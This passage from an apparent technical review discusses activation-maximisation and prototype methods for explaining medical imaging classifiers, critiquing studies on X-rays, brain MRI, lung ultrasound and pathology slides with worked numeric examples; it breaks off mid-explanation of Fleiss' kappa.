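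With VITAL, content from the reference images can get into the prototype even if the target unit ignores it. Görgün and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects a bird's beak. Grass appears in many bird photographs, so matching the photographs' activations would add grass to the prototype. They therefore weight each activation by its estimated relevance to the target for units inside the network, but the standard version for class outputs doesn't use this weighting.

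Suppose most of a hospital's pneumonia X-rays show the wires of a heart monitor. VITAL could include wires in the pneumonia prototype whether or not the network uses them to detect pneumonia. The prototype would then reflect the patients as much as the network. Görgün and colleagues mention medicine as a future application but did not test VITAL there.

### Adding a model of what images look like

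Instead of writing a rule such as "prefer smooth images", a researcher can train a second model on real images to estimate p(x), the probability of an image x. The objective becomes

x* = argmax [log p(class | x) + log p(x)]

The first term is high if the classifier assigns the image to the class, and the second is high if the image looks like the training data. By Bayes' rule, their sum equals log p(x | class) plus a constant, so the image that maximises it is the most probable member of the class, provided both models are accurate.

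The hand-written penalties fit this formula too. Using no penalty is equivalent to assuming that all images are equally probable, and using a squared penalty is equivalent to assuming that each pixel's value follows a bell curve centred on zero. The constraints therefore differ in how narrowly they define a plausible image.

Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues (2017), in *What do we need to build explainable AI systems*, bring this analysis to a medical readership. They take four cases from Montavon and colleagues, ranging from no image model to one that is overfitted, meaning that it has learned the peculiarities of its training images too closely. An invented example shows how the outcome changes. A faulty classifier gives these pneumonia probabilities to four images:

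- Static gets 99.9%.
- Healthy lungs with a hospital's text label in the corner get 99%.
- An ordinary X-ray of pneumonia gets 80%.
- An ordinary healthy X-ray gets 10%.

The table shows the objective's value for each image. The top row contains only the classifier's term, and the rows below add the score from an image model.

| Image model | Static | Healthy with label | Pneumonia | Healthy | Winner |
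|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.22 | −2.30 | Static |
| Loose | −20.00 | −0.11 | −0.22 | −2.30 | Healthy with label |
| Close | −50.00 | −1.01 | −0.22 | −1.30 | Pneumonia |
| Overfitted | −500.00 | −20.01 | −0.22 | 2.70 | Healthy |

Only the loose model exposes the fault, because it is strict enough to exclude static but penalises a text label only slightly. The close model produces a convincing picture of pneumonia, so a doctor who saw it would probably conclude that the classifier had learned the right signs. With the overfitted model, the optimisation mostly maximises p(x), so the result is a typical X-ray that would be much the same for a different classifier.

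Holzinger and colleagues say that anyone using activation maximisation to validate a classifier must especially avoid an overfitted image model, because it could hide the classifier's faults. A slightly loose image model, such as one that merely favours natural colours, can be enough. For someone who already trusts the classifier and wants to learn what a disease looks like, they consider a loose image model the greater risk, because the prototype may be far from any real image.

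The classifier's confidence does not show which case applies. Montavon and colleagues made separate prototypes of handwritten digits using a squared penalty, a learned image model and an image generator. The classifier classified all of them with full confidence, but only the learned model and the generator produced sharp, realistic digits.

### Searching with an image generator

A good estimate of p(x) is hard to learn for complex images. Many researchers use a generator instead, a network G that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into an image. The program keeps both the generator and the classifier fixed and optimises the code h:

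h* = argmax [a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖²]

The prototype is G(h*), the image that the generator G produces from the optimised code h*. In the version Nguyen and colleagues describe, the code has 4,096 numbers and the generator was trained on ImageNet photographs. Changing one number in the code alters many pixels together, so the images are far more coherent than those from pixel-by-pixel optimisation, but the search covers only images the generator can produce.

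A generator does not always hide a model's faults. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels, to imitate a programming error. The prototypes came out in the swapped colours, although the generator had learned from normal photographs. They also searched for images that would make a captioning network write that a bird was sitting on a branch, and got branches without birds. The network made the same mistake on a real photograph, still reporting a bird after they had edited the bird out.

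In both cases the generator could produce the odd colours and empty branches that served as evidence. But Nguyen and colleagues warn that when the generator is powerful, it is unclear whether a feature in the prototype comes from the generator, the classifier or both.

### A CycleGAN for lung lesions and breast ultrasound

*Explaining Clinical Decision Support Systems in Medical Imaging using Cycle-Consistent Activation Maximization* (Katzmann, Taubmann and colleagues, 2020) reports the most detailed medical experiment with a learned constraint. Its generators change a patient's image to raise the classifier's output for one class. The result is a heat map of those changes for that patient, not a free-standing prototype.

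The design is a CycleGAN, which trains two generators in opposite directions. For a classifier that separates malignant from benign lung lesions, G⁺ makes a lesion look more malignant to the classifier and G⁻ makes it look more benign. Two further networks, called discriminators, learn to tell generated images from real ones. The classifier stays fixed, and the generators never receive the true diagnoses. Each generator's training minimises the sum of four losses:

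- The activation loss is low if the classifier assigns the changed image to the desired class.
- The discriminator loss is low if the discriminator mistakes the changed image for a real one. It judges the image patch by patch.
- The cycle loss is low if the opposite generator can turn the changed image back into the original.
- The similarity loss is low if the changed image stays close to the original.

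After training, the program computes a relevance value for each place in the image:

R = Δ(G⁻(x), x) − Δ(G⁺(x), x)

Δ measures how much the image changed at a pixel. If a pixel changes by 0.30 to make the lesion look benign and by 0.05 to make it look malignant, R is 0.25. This positive value means that the pixel counted towards malignancy. The overlay shows positive values in red and negative values in blue.

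Katzmann and colleagues tested the method on small datasets, because earlier approaches with similar generators had needed 60,000 to 220,000 images. The lung dataset had 772 CT images of lesions, each 64 by 64 pixels and covering 45 by 45 millimetres. They took the labels from radiologists' ratings and left out borderline lesions. The second dataset had 780 breast ultrasound images, each 28 by 28 pixels. For comparison, they also used small photographs of cats and dogs, and of cars and trucks.

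The medical classifiers were mediocre. The lung classifier was right for 81% of the test images. The ultrasound classifier recognised 92% of one class but only 48% of the other.

The generators did change the classifiers' outputs. The average malignancy score of the lung test images was 0.47, rising to 0.82 after G⁺ and falling to 0.29 after G⁻. For ultrasound, the average was 0.66, rising to 0.87 after G⁺ and falling to 0.34 after G⁻.

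The researchers then asked people to rate the overlays from −4 to 4 without knowing which method had made them. People rated whether each overlay looked reasonable at a glance, made sense for the task and looked good. The study compared the CycleGAN with three heat-map methods, DeepSHAP, DeepTaylor and LRP. DeepTaylor was usually the best of the three, and the table gives the CycleGAN's average rating first and DeepTaylor's second.

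| Images | Raters | Reasonable | Makes sense | Looks good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 8 | 1.92 / −1.52 | 1.76 / −1.72 | 1.04 / −0.85 |
| Breast ultrasound | 11 | 1.45 / 0.91 | 1.33 / 0.90 | 1.72 / 0.75 |
| Cats and dogs | 9 | 0.67 / 1.91 | 0.72 / 2.16 | −0.12 / 0.70 |
| Cars and trucks | 6 | 0.95 / 2.43 | 1.49 / 2.70 | 0.49 / 1.75 |

The CycleGAN came first on both medical datasets and DeepTaylor on both sets of photographs. With so few raters, only the differences in the first two ratings for lung CT were statistically significant. Katzmann and colleagues think their method suits small, uniform datasets, because a CycleGAN has difficulty making realistic changes to very varied images.

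These ratings do not show whether the overlays would expose a faulty classifier. The lung raters were medical engineers with an average of 6.5 years' experience, not radiologists, and they judged whether an overlay looked sensible. An overlay that hid a fault behind plausible anatomy could have scored well. The study also left out every image the classifier got wrong, to avoid confusing the classifier's errors with errors in the overlay, but those are the images where a classifier's faults are most likely to matter. The researchers also did not plant a known shortcut to test whether the overlay would reveal it.

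The losses also affect what the method can show. The similarity loss discourages large changes, so the overlay might mark only a small area even if the classifier responds to the overall brightness of a scan. The discriminators were trained on the same scans as the classifier, so anything unusual in those scans counts as realistic. This helps to expose a classifier that relies on a text label found in many of the scans, since the generator may add or remove the label. But the method would not reveal the classifier's response to something that never occurs in the data.

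### Diffusion models and the 2026 proposal

Newer methods use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until an image appears. Many of them take a text prompt that steers the image. *Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) optimises the prompt so that the resulting images excite a chosen unit. It adjusts the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, so the prompt does not have to consist of real words. It draws new random noise at every optimisation step, so the final prompt has to work for many images.

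Realistic images can still reveal shortcuts. For the class "padlock", the method produced a pattern of wood with no padlock, which suggests that the classifier associates padlocks with wooden doors. Pennisi and colleagues automated this check. They generate ten images for an important feature of a class, use another model to outline the named object, and flag the feature as spurious if the object fills too little of the picture. On X-rays this would require a model that can reliably outline pneumonia, and even then a small area would not prove a fault, because some signs of disease are small.

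DEXTER (2025), by some of the same researchers, searches for prompts made of real words. People can read these prompts, but the restriction to real words limits the search further. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests DEXTER on one internal feature of DINOv3, a large vision network. DEXTER's best image reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. One feature in a competitor's test is thin evidence, but the restriction to real words is a plausible explanation for the gap. A class such as "padlock" has a name, while many internal features correspond to textures or shapes that are hard to put into words. That would be a problem for medical images too, where the difference between two kinds of lung shadow may be obvious to a radiologist but hard to describe.

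Zhou and colleagues also object to looking for a single best image. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, but even that sequence is extremely unlikely, and a typical one has about 600 heads. Similarly, the image with the highest score can be unlike any typical image that excites the unit.

They propose to describe a unit by a whole distribution of images, q. It should give the unit an average activation of at least m, and otherwise stay as close as possible to the distribution of natural images, p. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical. The solution has a simple form:

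q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

Here s(x) is the unit's activation, and β is larger for a higher target m. With β = 0.5, an activation 5 units higher multiplies an image's probability, relative to its natural frequency, by e^2.5, or about 12. The logarithm of the formula is log p(x) + β · s(x), which has the same form as the objective in Holzinger and colleagues. The difference is that this method draws many images from the distribution instead of searching for its peak.

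Zhou and colleagues' method, EnergyDPS, generates the images using a diffusion model without a text prompt. At each step, the program estimates what the finished image will look like, computes the gradient of the unit's activation for that estimate, and changes the image in the direction that raises the activation. Four people rated how clear a concept the images showed, on a scale from 1 to 4, for 100 random features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder on DINOv3. EnergyDPS averaged about 2.9, while MACO and DiffExplainer each averaged about 2.

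In one of their examples, images that moderately excited one feature showed a tennis court, often without a ball. As the activation rose, the ball became prominent and the court varied more. A prototype with the highest possible activation would have shown the ball and hidden the feature's response to the court. If a medical feature behaved similarly, its strongest images might show a lung shadow while its moderate ones showed a shortcut, such as the wires of a heart monitor.

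The formula still depends on p. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a model of natural images may favour natural-looking results and miss unnatural patterns that the network uses.

### What a photograph generator would do with a medical network

None of these newer methods has yet been convincingly tested on medical images as a form of activation maximisation. The main experiments with DiffExplainer used ImageNet photographs and faces, and EnergyDPS and MACO were tested on networks trained on photographs. The nearest medical case is *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024), which applies a similarly named method, DiffEx, to classifiers including one for retinal health. DiffEx uses a vision-language model to compile a hierarchy of attributes that can be described in words, and a text-to-image model to help explain the classifier's decisions in terms of those attributes. Like other text-based methods,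 it therefore has difficulty revealing a fault that nobody has put into words.

A ready-made photograph generator would be easy to use on a chest X-ray classifier, but the results would be hard to trust. The photograph that most activates the pneumonia unit might show fog behind a fence, because fog is cloudy and a fence has stripes like ribs. This could show which textures the unit responds to, but not where in the lung cloudiness would activate it.

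A text-to-image model's training images may include some X-rays, which creates the opposite risk. The model could draw the textbook signs of pneumonia because they appear in those X-rays, and the classifier might give the image a high score for pneumonia without having learned those signs.

Zhou and colleagues provide indirect evidence on mismatched generators. They replaced their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. The average score on one automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, although a second measure barely changed. Faces and ImageNet pictures are both photographs, so the mismatch between a generator trained on photographs and X-rays would be much greater.

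A generator trained on X-rays would avoid the fog and fence-like patterns. It would need many scans, since generators of the kind Katzmann and colleagues used tend to work poorly with little data, and overfitting also becomes more likely. If none of those scans include a hospital's text label, the generator may be unable to draw one, and the prototype will look clean even if the classifier depends on the label.

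## Results on X-rays and brain scans

Researchers can test activation maximisation on medical scans by training a network on something whose appearance is already known. Eitel and colleagues drew artificial lesions on brain scans, trained networks to detect them, and could clearly see the lesions' shapes in the prototypes. When they then tried a natural difference, between men's and women's brains, they could not interpret the results. Studies of chest X-rays and brain tumours had similar difficulties, though most of them tested something other than a single disease that the network had learned well.

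### Planted lesions in brain scans

The scans came from 1,854 mostly healthy people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Eitel and colleagues took 136,080 flat slices from them and drew lesions on about half. The lesions were round blobs with soft edges in one version of the data and squares with sharp edges in the other. For each version, a small network with five convolutional layers learned to tell slices with lesions from slices without.

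The two networks' balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on both classes, was 99.61% for the round lesions and 99.35% for the squares.

The researchers then maximised individual channels, starting from random noise and making 200 updates. First-layer channels produced wavy stripes, much as they do in networks trained on photographs. In the square-lesion network, square spots appeared in the second layer, and by the third layer nearly square rectangles of several sizes filled the image. A third-layer channel in the round-lesion network produced a dense honeycomb. The fourth and fifth layers produced more intricate versions of the same patterns. The edges in the pictures also matched those of the lesions, sharp for the square-lesion network and soft for the round-lesion one.

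So the method can recover a simple shape that a network has learned from brain scans. But this is close to the easiest test, because every lesion in a dataset had the same shape and nothing else separated the two classes. Eitel and colleagues also judged the prototypes themselves, knowing which lesion shapes they had drawn. A honeycomb suggests round lesions to someone looking for them, but another viewer might see only a texture. The result would be more convincing if people who had never seen the training images could name the shape from the prototypes alone.

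### Telling men's brains from women's

For the harder test, Eitel and colleagues trained a 3D version of the network to classify whole brain scans by sex. It reached a balanced accuracy of 92.22%. The first-layer channels again gave stripes, but the deeper ones gave blurry, grainy textures with no recognisable anatomy. They call these patterns ambiguous.

They suspect that the network needed more data. Setting aside scans for validation and testing left only about 1,190 for training, compared with 81,135 slices for each lesion network. They also cite earlier work in which sex classifiers were still improving at 8,000 scans. If they are right, the pictures should become clearer as the network improves.

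Another possible explanation is the way the scans were prepared. Before training, software warped every brain to fit a standard template. This removed most of the difference in overall size, which is one of the more obvious average differences between men's and women's brains. The network may have had to combine many slight differences spread across the brain, leaving no single shape for a prototype to show.

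The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the sex network had less data than the lesion networks, worked in 3D rather than 2D, and had classes that differed naturally rather than by planted lesions. Planting square lesions in the same 1,190 or so 3D scans would help. If the squares showed up in the prototypes, neither the small dataset nor the third dimension could be the main problem.

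Eitel and colleagues suggest next trying a disease with a distinctive appearance, such as progressive supranuclear palsy, in which part of the brainstem shrinks until its outline on a scan resembles a hummingbird. A radiologist would know at once whether a prototype contained that outline.

### What the regularisers did to one channel

The same paper compares regularisers on a single fifth-layer channel of the square-lesion network. Each run had 256 updates.

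| Operation | Effect on the prototype |
|---|---|
| Random brightness change | Altered the contrast, and strong settings brightened the whole image |
| Rotation | Left artefacts at the borders but dimmed some overly bright edges |
| Shifting | Left artefacts at the borders and made the pattern denser |
| Resizing | Left artefacts at the borders and made the pattern sharper |
| Random cropping | Zoomed in strongly and smoothed the pattern |
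| Total variation denoising | Smoothed the image slightly |
| Switching bilateral filter | Smoothed the image too much |

The switching bilateral filter replaces only pixels that look noisy compared with their neighbours. Eitel and colleagues think the dark background of the scans may have made it too aggressive. Some combinations of operations worked better than single ones. For instance, adding random brightness changes softened the artefacts that rotation left at the borders.

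The paper calls the random brightness change "jitter", a word that usually means shifting the image by a few pixels. Anyone copying its jitter settings should check which operation they refer to.

These results are weak evidence of how well rotation or shifting could work in general. The program applied most of the operations only at every 50th update, or five times per run, so the optimisation had dozens of updates to rebuild whatever an operation had disrupted. Shifting the image at every update leaves a fragile pattern no time to re-form. The comparison also used a channel whose correct answer was known. Eitel and colleagues hoped that some combination would make the sex prototypes readable too, but they had not found one.

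### A chest X-ray network before and after retraining

Gianluca Carloni's thesis, *Human-aligned Deep Learning*, reports the most direct attempt to make class prototypes from chest X-rays. Carloni trained on 86,524 images from ChestX-ray14, a public collection with labels for common chest diseases, and measured accuracy on another 25,596. All the images were resized to 448 by 448 pixels.

The networks' first task was to decide whether an X-ray showed any finding, with all the disease labels merged into one class. The second was to tell male patients from female ones. Carloni chose this task because a network that can infer a patient's sex from an anonymous scan might also use that information as a shortcut, and a prototype might reveal how.

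For both tasks, Carloni started from VGG16 with weights learned from ImageNet photographs. In one setting, Carloni froze this "backbone" and trained only the final layer, while in the other every layer was trained.

| Task | Frozen backbone | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or no finding | 66.76% | 68.98% |
| Male or female | 79.79% | 95.81% |

The prototypes were much harder to interpret than those Carloni had made from photograph classifiers, and they became more abstract after retraining. Carloni sums this up in the thesis as "Accuracy Rises, Interpretability Falls". Carloni judged interpretability personally, without ratings or a radiologist's opinion.

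The accuracy figures do not fit well with the slogan's suggestion that more accurate networks have less readable prototypes. Retraining improved accuracy by only 2 percentage points in the finding network and by 16 in the sex network, yet the thesis describes the prototypes as getting worse in both. The frozen sex network was also more accurate than the retrained finding network, although the frozen networks had the more readable prototypes. In both retrained networks, the inner layers had adapted to X-rays.

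This also casts doubt on the better pictures. When the backbone is frozen, the final layer can use only features learned from photographs. Suppose one channel responds to animal fur, and hazy lungs happen to activate it slightly. The final layer could give that channel a large weight for "finding", and the prototype would then contain fur. The fur would be easier to recognise than an abstract texture, but it would show what the network had learned from photographs of animals. The retrained network's prototype could be more faithful even if it were unreadable.

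A researcher could check this by comparing prototypes of the same channels before and after retraining to see which patterns were already there. In the thesis *Unveiling CNN Layer Contributions*, Mukaj (2024) visualised several networks for classifying photographs of skin lesions, before and after retraining. Mukaj reports that the retrained networks' patterns match diagnostic features of skin cancer, but that the complexity of medical images makes such pictures hard to interpret.

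The "finding" class is a poor test of whether disease prototypes can be readable. It merges conditions that look very different, such as an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung, so it is unclear what a good prototype would look like. The network had not learned the class well either. If 60% of the X-rays had a finding, a program that labelled every X-ray "finding" would score 60%, not far below the retrained network's 69%.

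The unreadable prototypes for sex are harder to explain, because the network was nearly 96% accurate and had clearly learned something. One obvious cue is the soft shadow that breast tissue casts over the lower lungs. A readable "female" prototype might have contained two such shadows, but Carloni could not tell from the pictures what the network was using.

The "female" prototype from the frozen network also changed greatly with the step size, the strength of the penalty on pixel values and the amount of shifting. The thesis found photograph prototypes much more stable. When different settings give different pictures and none of them resembles anatomy, there is no good reason to prefer one.

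### Four penalties modelled on chest X-rays

Carloni next tried to push the prototypes towards the general appearance of an X-ray. The program minimised a total loss with five terms:

L = −a(x) + λ₁L_H + λ₂L_N + λ₃L_S + λ₄L_F

The first term rewards a high activation, and the other four are penalties weighted by the λs.

The symmetry penalty compares the left half of the image with a mirror image of the right half:

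L_S = mean of (x_left − flip(x_right))²

The histogram penalty compares how often each brightness occurs. Here h is the distribution of brightness in the prototype, and g is a smooth distribution based on the average of all the training X-rays:

L_H = ½ [KL(h‖g) + KL(g‖h)]

The noise penalty imitates the grain of an X-ray. X-ray photons arrive at random, and the variance of a random photon count equals its mean. For each 5 by 5 window, the program therefore compares the mean brightness m with the variance v:

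L_N = mean of (m − v)²

The frequency penalty compares the strengths of the broad and fine wave patterns in the prototype with those in the average X-ray x̄, where F is the Fourier transform:

L_F = mean of (|F(x)| − |F(x̄)|)²

Carloni found it hard to balance the penalties against each other, and the prototypes were generally no easier to interpret than before. The thesis concludes that simple activation maximisation is not enough for networks retrained on medical images.

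The penalties themselves may be part of the problem. Healthy chests are only roughly symmetrical, and many diseases affect one side. If a pneumonia-like shadow appears in the right lung during optimisation, fading it or copying it into the left lung can reduce the symmetry penalty. Either change makes the image less representative of one-sided pneumonia.

A less obvious flaw of the frequency penalty is that a prototype matching the average X-ray will be blurry. The average of more than 86,000 X-rays has much less fine detail than any real one, because the edges of ribs and blood vessels fall in slightly different places in each patient. Similarly, two striped images average to plain grey if the bright stripes of one fall exactly on the dark stripes of the other. MACO avoids this problem by measuring the wave strengths in each photograph separately and averaging those.

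This flaw would also make two of the penalties conflict, because the noise penalty encourages grain and the frequency penalty discourages it.

The effect of the noise penalty also depends on how the software scales brightness, because the penalty is lowest when the variance equals the mean. On a scale from 0 to 255, a mean of 100 gives a target variance of 100, which is a standard deviation of 10, or light grain. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mean of 0.5 gives a target variance of 0.5, but the variance cannot exceed 0.25, which it reaches when half the pixels are black and half are white. The penalty would then be 0.25 for smooth grey and only about 0.06 for harsh static, so it would encourage the static that regularisers are supposed to remove.

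Correcting these flaws might make the prototypes look more like X-rays, but would not necessarily make the signs of disease easier to see, because all four penalties describe how X-rays look in general.

### Filters that match tumours, and pictures that are still hard to read

Natekar and colleagues had already tried activation maximisation on networks that outline brain tumours when Eitel and colleagues applied it to brain-imaging networks, believing they were the first. Natekar and colleagues used BraTS 2018, a public set of MRI scans on which experts have outlined each tumour and its parts. They trained three networks of different designs on 2D slices and tested them on 48 scans.

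The usual score for this task is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the network's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. If each outline covers 100 pixels and they share 83 of them, the score is 0.83.

| Region | DenseUnet | ResUnet | SimUnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tumour | 0.830 | 0.788 | 0.743 |
| Tumour core | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.693 |
| Enhancing tumour | 0.685 | 0.649 | 0.523 |

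The core excludes the swelling around the tumour, and the enhancing part brightens after an injection of contrast dye. Natekar and colleagues wanted to compare common designs rather than achieve record scores.

Before making any prototypes, they looked for filters that respond to a recognisable region of the brain. The method, called network dissection, runs all the scans through the network and finds the activation level that each filter exceeds at only 1% of places. It then marks those places on each scan and compares them with an expert's outline of the region. The score is the area that both mark divided by the total area that either marks. If a filter marks 120 pixels, the expert marks 100 and they share 80, the total area is 140 pixels and the score is 80/140, or 0.57.

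In all three networks, some filters matched a meaningful region. One marked the whole tumour, for example, and another appeared to mark the swelling. A third marked the brain's grey and white matter, which nobody had labelled in the training data. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, a 2024 review, also describes a follow-up in which Kori and colleagues worked with a radiologist and traced a progression from edges in the lower layers to the tumour in the upper ones.

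These matches are encouraging, but the way they were produced and selected makes them look somewhat stronger than they are. Natekar and colleagues chose the 1% level because it gave the best results, and they cleaned up each marked area by deleting specks and keeping only the largest patch inside the brain. They show selected filters and do not report what share of all filters match something. Tumour filters are also to be expected, because a network trained to outline tumours needs some tumour-like signal in its later layers. The grey and white matter filter is more surprising, but without expert outlines they could confirm it only by eye.

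For the prototypes, they maximised single filters with this objective:

x* = argmax [a(x) − ζ·TV(x) − γ·D(x, s) − λ‖x‖²]

TV is total variation, and D measures how far the image is from a template s, the average of the training scans. The published formula adds the D term instead of subtracting it, which would push the image away from the template. That is probably a misprint, because the paper reports that a stronger setting made the images more brain-like. The weight γ was about 0.01 and ζ about 0.00001. At each step the program shifted the image by about 8 pixels and rotated it by about 10 degrees.

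These constraints changed the prototypes from repetitive noise to images with distinct shapes and textures. Shifting had the largest effect, and shifts of even 2 or 3 pixels removed much of the noise. But the constraints themselves added some of this structure. Strengthening the template term gave the image a brain-like oval outline, so an oval in one of these prototypes is not evidence that the filter responds to the shape of a brain.

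Natekar and colleagues write that the patterns are harder to interpret than those from networks trained on photographs, and that it is unclear whether they faithfully show what the filters detect. They say radiologists would be needed to find out which regularisers give medically useful images, but no radiologist assessed the patterns.

Natekar and colleagues could also have run a better test by comparing each filter's prototype with its dissection result. If dissection shows that a filter marks whole tumours, its prototype should contain something like tumour tissue, and a radiologist could judge whether it does. They propose this comparison but leave it for later work.

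Such a comparison would help to show whether entangled criteria make prototypes unreadable. Some of these filters seem quite specialised, yet the prototypes were still hard to read. This suggests a problem with the pictures, but the evidence is weak. The filters pictured may not be the specialised ones, and a filter that marks the right region may still combine several signs, such as brightness, texture and a sharp border, to find it.

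### Measuring the changes in a liver scan

If the final image is hard to read, a researcher can measure how its features changed during optimisation. Couteaux, Nempont and colleagues (2019) did this in the liver tumour study, *Towards Interpretability of Segmentation Networks by analyzing DeepDreams*, and plotted each measured feature as a curve. A flat curve suggests that the network is insensitive to the feature. They ran a controlled experiment to show that the curves can distinguish sensitivity from insensitivity.

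If the tumour's roundness rises from 0.6 to 0.9 during optimisation and its brightness rises by 40%, but its size hardly changes, the network appears to respond to roundness and brightness but not to size. These measurements are much easier to report and to compare between networks than an impression of a strange picture.

However, the curves cover only the features someone chose to measure. If a network relied on a text label in the corner of the scan, the curves would not show this unless one of them tracked text. Related features are also hard to separate. A tumour that gets brighter against dark tissue also gains contrast, so the curves for brightness and contrast both rise even if the network uses only one of these features.

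### Alzheimer's disease and lung infections

None of the prototypes so far represents a single disease. Gustav and colleagues made prototypes for individual tissue classes, but from microscope slides. Two smaller studies in radiology come closer to representing a single disease.

In the thesis *Learning Shape Features and Abstractions in 3D Convolutional Neural Networks*, Md Motiur Rahman Sagar trained 3D networks to detect Alzheimer's disease in 1,283 MRI scans from American and Australian studies. Sagar's positive class combined patients with Alzheimer's and patients with mild cognitive impairment, an earlier stage that often leads to it.

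Six network designs scored between 62.02% and 76.74% on 129 test scans. Since 71 of those scans came from healthy people, always answering "healthy" would have scored 55%. Adding shifted and mirrored copies of the training scans raised one design's score from 65.89% to 74.42%.

Sagar maximised one randomly chosen filter in each of that network's four layers and displayed slices of the resulting 3D images. The patterns became more complex with depth, but none was recognisable. Sagar took the growing complexity as a sign that the network had learned useful features.

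That inference is weak because deeper filters depend on a larger part of the scan, so their prototypes can contain more complex patterns whether or not the filters are useful. The thesis also contains a counterexample, since only networks with filters of 3 by 3 by 3 points showed the increase in complexity, but the most accurate design used filters of 7 by 7 by 7. The thesis did not maximise the Alzheimer's output, so it has no prototype of the disease.

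Miao and Matveev did maximise outputs for particular diseases. In 2025 they trained VGG-16 to sort lung ultrasound images into COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia and healthy lungs, and they report the clearest success of any of these studies. Doctors look for three main signs in such images:

- A-lines are evenly spaced echoes parallel to the surface of the lung, and they were bright in the picture for healthy lungs.
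- B-lines are bright streaks running from the lung's surface to the bottom of the screen, and they stood out in the picture for COVID-19.
- Consolidation is lung tissue so dense that it looks like liver. The picture for bacterial pneumonia had uneven bright spots, which Miao and Matveev read as this sign.

They add that the signs agree with clinical descriptions and with Grad-CAM heat maps, and that activation maximisation picked them out more precisely.

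There are several reasons to be cautious. Miao and Matveev report accuracy only on the training images, and a network can reach their figure of 94% by memorising those images. They work in computational mathematics, and they interpreted the pictures themselves, knowing which disease each one represented. The pictures also seem to be altered patient scans, because the paper compares the size of their highlighted areas with that of the heat maps. If so, some of the A-lines and B-lines may have been in the scans before the optimisation began.

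Miao and Matveev's most useful observation may be that the borders of the ultrasound image lit up along with the B-lines in the COVID-19 picture, probably because both look like rays. They warn that this could cause wrong diagnoses and suggest processing the borders before training. An easy test, which doesn't require reading more prototypes, would be to black out the borders of real scans and see whether the COVID-19 score falls.

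## Results on tissue slides

The best test so far of whether doctors can read synthesised prototypes is a 2026 study of tissue slides by Gustav and colleagues, in which four pathologists had to name the tissue in each image. The pathologists agreed fairly well on real tissue but poorly on prototypes of the same types. Gustav and colleagues argue that the ambiguity in such pictures comes from the pathology, not the method, but their results only partly support this.

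A tissue slide is a thin slice of tissue, usually stained with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei purple, and eosin, which turns most other material pink. A scanned slide can be 100,000 pixels wide, so software cuts it into small patches. These patches should suit activation maximisation better than X-rays do, because prototypes tend to repeat textures. A patch of fat or tumour is mostly one repeated texture, whereas a chest X-ray shows one heart in a fixed place.

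### A prototype of womb cancer

Mohammadi, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised learning and interpretability for endometrial whole slide image diagnosis*, made an early attempt with biopsies of the womb lining. Their classifier labelled each slide as malignant, benign or insufficient (too little tissue for a diagnosis). A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet photographs turned each patch of 256 by 256 pixels into 1,024 numbers, and a second network weighted the patches to label the slide. The classifier labelled 87.04% of the 911 test slides correctly, compared with the 65% that would be correct if every slide were labelled benign.

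To make the prototypes, Mohammadi and colleagues started from a patch of zeros and made 1,000 updates to raise each class logit in turn. Their pathologists thought the malignant prototype strongly resembled epithelial cells, which are roundish, with round nuclei and clear borders. Endometrial cancer grows from epithelium, the tissue that lines surfaces and forms glands. The researchers concluded from this resemblance and their heat maps that the classifier was "highly unlikely" to be relying on a spurious correlation such as staining or the amount of tissue.

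This single prototype doesn't show what separates cancer from healthy tissue, because healthy womb lining also contains epithelium, and the heat maps marked epithelium as evidence of cancer even in benign slides. The round shapes might also come partly from the photographs used to train ResNet50, which include honeycombs and bubbles. Nobody asked the pathologists to identify the malignant prototype without being told which one it was.

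Mohammadi and colleagues split their slides in a way that gives better evidence about staining. They kept all the slides from two staining laboratories out of training, and these made up 694 of the 911 test slides. Accuracy was slightly higher on the test set than on validation slides from laboratories included in training (85.57%), which would be surprising if the classifier relied heavily on one laboratory's colours. The amount of tissue, however, should influence the classifier, since one of the three classes is defined by having too little.

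### Nine tissues and eleven cancers

Gustav and colleagues used UNI, a vision transformer with 24 layers that other researchers had already trained on pathology images. They froze it and trained only a linear classifier on top. If z is the list of numbers that UNI produces for a patch, the logit for class c is

logit_c = w_c · z + b_c

where the weights w_c and the constant b_c are all that the new training sets. So a class prototype, which took 8,192 updates, shows what pushes UNI's existing features in one particular direction.

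The first task used NCT-CRC-HE-100K, a public collection of 100,000 patches from bowel cancer slides. Its nine classes are fat, background, debris, lymphocytes (a type of white blood cell), mucus, smooth muscle, normal bowel lining, stroma (the fibrous tissue around a tumour) and tumour epithelium. The classifier labelled 92% of patches correctly.

The second task used patches of eleven cancers from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection, and the classifier reached 86% accuracy. Four pathologists then labelled real patches and prototypes from both tasks, and could answer that they were unsure.

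### What a kappa of 0.31 means

Gustav and colleagues summarise the pathologists' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of pathologists who give an image the same label, averaged over all images. Pₑ is the share that would match by chance, given how often the pathologists use each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

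Four pathologists form six pairs. Suppose they label three images as follows:

| Image | Labels | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 fat | 6 of 6 |
| B | 3 stroma, 1 muscle | 3 of 6 |
| C | 2 stroma, 2 muscle | 2 of 6 |

The average, P, is 0.61. Of the twelve labels, four are fat, five are stroma and three are muscle, so Pₑ is (4/12)² + (5/12)² + (3/12)², or 0.35. Kappa is then (0.61 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or about 0.40.

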